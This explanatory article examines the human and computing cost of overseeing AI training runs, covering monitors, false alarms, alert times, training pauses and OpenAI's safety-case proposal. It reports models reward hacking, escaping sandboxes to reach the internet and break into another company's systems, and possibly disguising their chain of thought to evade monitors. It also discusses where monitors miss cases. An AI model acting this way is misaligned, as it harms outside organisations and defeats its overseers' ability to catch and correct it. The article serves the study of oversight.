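Developers can undo what a model has learned with unusual ease because they save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. Restoring a checkpoint does not repair damage the model has done to outside systems, such as deleting a stranger's database. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company returned one model to an earlier checkpoint in February 2026, losing three days of training, after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer,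 and was adding excessive caveats to its answers to exploit a reward meant for honesty.

A training episode that does no damage itself can still teach the model harmful behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. For a language model, an environment is a task together with its tools and its grader. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete its tasks, and it went further than any of the company's other models tested in the same simulations. Reviewers therefore have a reason to look for cheating even in a perfect sandbox, and to find it before the model is trained much further.

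People have also long used small samples to teach models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons of short clips that covered less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour. A second model learned from these comparisons to predict what people would prefer, and its predictions supplied the reward for behaviour that people hadn't seen. This works because a preference shown in a few clips usually applies to many others. It doesn't help in the search for a rare harm, because reviewing 1,000 harmless transcripts reveals little about whether the next one is harmless.

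### Letting a monitor choose what people read

A monitor is a program that checks transcripts and flags suspicious ones. It can be a small classifier, like its forerunner, the Atari blocker, or a second language model with instructions on what to look for.

In the run of one million episodes, suppose a monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. People then have to read 90 harmful episodes and about 1,000 harmless ones, which takes about 91 hours. They find about one harmful episode per hour, compared with one per 830 hours in the random sample. One in 12 of the episodes they read is harmful, instead of one in 10,000, so they should overlook fewer harmful ones.

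Reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms, and a small change in the false-alarm rate would have a large effect on the total hours. At a rate of 1 per cent, they would spend 830 hours reading 10,000 harmless episodes. At 5 per cent, they would spend 4,200 hours, more than the random sample took, but would still find 30 times as many harmful episodes as the sample did.

The ten episodes that the monitor misses are a harder problem. They probably have something in common, such as a kind of harm that the monitor's designers never thought of. People can find them only by reading unflagged episodes at random, and would need to read about 260,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one (last row of the table). Random human review can therefore reveal a monitor's misses only when there are many of them.

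Developers can reduce false alarms by using several monitors in sequence. If the first flags 5 per cent of harmless episodes and the second clears 98 per cent of those, only 0.1 per cent of harmless episodes reach a person. But each added monitor also misses some harmful episodes. Two monitors that each catch 90 per cent of them catch 81 per cent together if their errors are independent, and three catch 73 per cent. The first monitor therefore has to catch nearly all harmful episodes, even if it raises many false alarms, because the later ones check only what it flags.

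### How long a full review would take

After its first search, Anthropic examined a much larger collection of about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million (1.9 per cent) that the scan flagged. The company found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The table shows how long people would have needed to read the same transcripts, again assuming five minutes per transcript and 2,000 hours per working year.

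| Transcripts | Number | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 141,000 | 11,750 | 6 |
| An example run | 1 million | 83,000 | 42 |
| Passed to Claude for review | 9.2 million | 767,000 | 380 |
| Anthropic's second search | 481 million | 40 million | 20,000 |

The 481 million transcripts give a sense of how much text a large developer has to oversee, but not of the size of one training run, because they came from many evaluations, training environments and logs of helper agents. Reviewing even the 1.9 per cent that the first scan picked out would have taken 380 people a year.

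Five minutes per transcript may also be far too short. The evaluation runs behind the four incidents each contained 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model, and the harmful part of a transcript can be a few lines long. If each transcript took an hour to read, reading all of the example run would take 500 working years, and reading the random sample of 30,000 would take 15.

### The computing cost of automated monitoring

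Developers have therefore turned to software for nearly all of the reading, which replaces wages with computing power. The clearest published figure comes from OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used for the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce text, as opposed to updating it. OpenAI added that this share varies substantially between workloads.

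This percentage excludes the computing power needed to update the model. If producing episodes used half of a run's computing power, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra cost.

In the August system, small detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produced. Suspicious cases went to automated investigators that used progressively more computing power. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training with tools on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Before that, it had monitored the runs it considered riskiest, but not every run with tools.

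OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, gives a fuller account and describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The small detectors form the first layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The second is a language model that reads an agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and the third is an investigating agent that can read the whole record and run code to test its findings. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

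Such layers save computing power in the same way that a monitor saves human hours. Suppose the language model in the second layer uses a fifth as much computing power as the activity it reads. If the detectors pass on one-tenth of all activity, the second layer adds 2 per cent to the total. But reinforcement-learning runs on OpenAI's most advanced models, the work that most needs watching, skip the detectors and go straight to the second layer, which would then add the full 20 per cent.

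OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5 per cent of the episodes that the detectors don't flag. According to Diario TI, the company does this because it is unsure whether the detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the detectors missed ten harmful episodes in a million, the sample would have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one. If they missed 100, the chance would be over 99 per cent. A human team would need 4,200 hours to read the 50,000 episodes in that sample. The sample helps only if the second layer recognises what the detectors missed, which is doubtful for a danger that nobody has described to either.

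### From an alert to a pause

Most of these monitors raise an alarm only after the model has acted. Under its August procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it paged the safety, security and research teams. They were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

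Response time is counted from when the monitor detects something, which may be some time after the model has acted. In October, the second layer was checking the most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With a 30-minute wait for the check, 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for the human decision, an hour and a half could pass between a harmful action and the pause, even if everyone met their targets. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take another 540 in that time.

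Real alerts can come faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September 2026 case in which a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That response time is good for a software team but hundreds of times slower than the roughly one second a Pong overseer took to judge a move, and the response came after the model had already reached the internet.

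OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from a more serious July incident through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into another company's systems. A slow alert can still be valuable because many harmful plans take hours, and stopping one halfway may prevent most of the damage. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

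In August 2026, Anthropic described a classifier for its evaluations that recognises attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now operates in the company's higher-risk training environments. Like the Atari blocker, it acts without waiting for a person, so every false alarm ends an episode the model could have learned from.

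Anthropic reports that when it tested both types of monitor on its own incidents, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, while a new set of monitors that read transcripts afterwards missed one incident. The test is small, and by the same 95 per cent calculation as before, even a monitor that caught four incidents out of four could miss about half of all similar ones. The company also built these monitors after seeing the incidents, so they were likely to do better on those incidents than on new ones.

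The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review and had not verified the company's fixes.

### Why developers hesitate to penalise what a monitor finds

Penalties for blocked actions taught the Atari agents to attempt fewer of them, but the same penalty is risky for a language model. Monitors get much of their information from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If the reward drops whenever that reasoning looks suspicious, the model can raise its reward by writing innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. The monitor would then flag fewer episodes, and developers might mistake this for better behavior.

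Anthropic gives this concern as its reason for avoiding training on the chain of thought, though it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It also modified its blocking classifier for training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier. OpenAI has a similar guideline that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

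Applying only part of the penalty for misbehaviour, to keep a monitor reliable, affects the cost of oversight over a long run. Misbehaviour may decline more slowly, and developers may have to handle flags at a steady rate until the run ends. They can still improve the model's behaviour by other means, such as fixing the environments that reward cheating.

### The people who judge the flags

Automated monitoring leaves people with fewer cases to review, but these are the ones that software couldn't settle. Neither OpenAI's statement of 18 August nor Anthropic's of 31 August gives the number of alerts people received or the hours they spent on these cases.

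The on-call time alone could be substantial. Keeping one person from each of OpenAI's three teams on call around the clock for a 30-day run would take

3 × 30 × 24 = 2,160 hours

People on call can work or sleep between alerts, so 2,160 hours on call demand less of them than 2,160 hours of watching. But on-call time still grows with the length of the run, even if there are few alerts. OpenAI could reduce the on-call time per run by having the same three people cover several runs at once, as long as two alerts rarely arrive together.

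Anthropic's account of how it checks training environments shows the human work more clearly. Software reviews every environment before and during a run, and a person must judge each one it flags. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and problems were arising faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for reward hacking. Each flagged environment had to be fixed before it could return to training.

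Checking environments can take much less time than checking episodes, because a single environment may produce thousands of episodes. If a run used 1,000 environments and each took two hours to inspect, the job would take 2,000 hours whether the run had one million episodes or 100 million. If automated checks flagged 10 per cent of the environments and people inspected only those, it would take 200 hours. Inspecting environments before the run also lets people remove the cause of cheating, whereas transcript review finds cheating after the model has begun to learn from it. However, inspectors have to imagine what a model might do in an environment, without a transcript of what it did.

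Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for too long. Such mistakes are understandable if most flags are false. In the earlier example, where one flagged episode in 12 was harmful, a hurried reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 92 per cent of the time. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should reduce these errors but will make each flag take longer to review.

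The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now describes this as a gap in its earlier work. The harm in the 2026 incidents took place on other organisations' computers, so it was too late to contain by the time anyone could have read a transcript.

### Pauses in training

When monitoring falls short, a developer can stop training until it improves. The table lists the stoppages that the two companies announced in 2026.

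| Developer | Announced or began | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Changes to production training environments | About a month |
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |

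OpenAI used the two weeks in August to test and harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September stoppage lasted 11 days. Anthropic, which paused some training, said it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

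A pause takes none of the overseers' time, but it delays the model and occupies other staff. During its security work in 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At 2,000 hours a year each, they would have worked 25,000 hours a month, more than the 22,000 hours it would take to judge 100 million game frames one by one. Much of that effort went into protecting the company's systems from attack, so only part of it counts toward overseeing training. Still, it suggests that the largest share of human effort in oversight at these companies may go into building safe environments, and that counting the hours spent reading transcripts would miss most of the work.

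Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of new models, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any security incidents.

### Safety cases and what has changed since

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to justify a run before continuing it. It called for structured safety documentation for every reinforcement-learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and acknowledges that the same rigor is hard to achieve for AI models.

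The proposal includes live monitoring that catches nearly all misbehaviour of known types, alerts to a person on call, manual checks of training data and tamper-proof records of agents' activity. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. This improves on a procedure that depends on people answering their pagers, because a slow response then delays training instead of giving the model longer to act, although the model can still act until the deadline passes.

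Under the proposal, a colleague outside the training team would also write a report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the team would have to answer it. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If ten people each spent a 40-hour week on this, it would take 400 hours per run. That time would not rise with the number of episodes, as it does when people watch them, but people would have to return to the case whenever a new fault undermined it. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

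Diario TI reports that by late October OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run on models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, and most of the work done by somewhat weaker ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company considers it responsible to train such models only without live internet access. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training than after release because it is less certain at that stage how the model will behave. Cutting off internet access makes after-the-fact review more defensible because developers can undo more of the possible harm.

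OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In December, InfoCom reported OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on how far models may advance. The criteria for passing the first limit centre on how well developers can monitor the models. If monitoring keeps getting harder, the 20 per cent overhead is unlikely to provide the same protection for later models, and developers will need more people to judge what the monitors can't, or monitors that use more compute.
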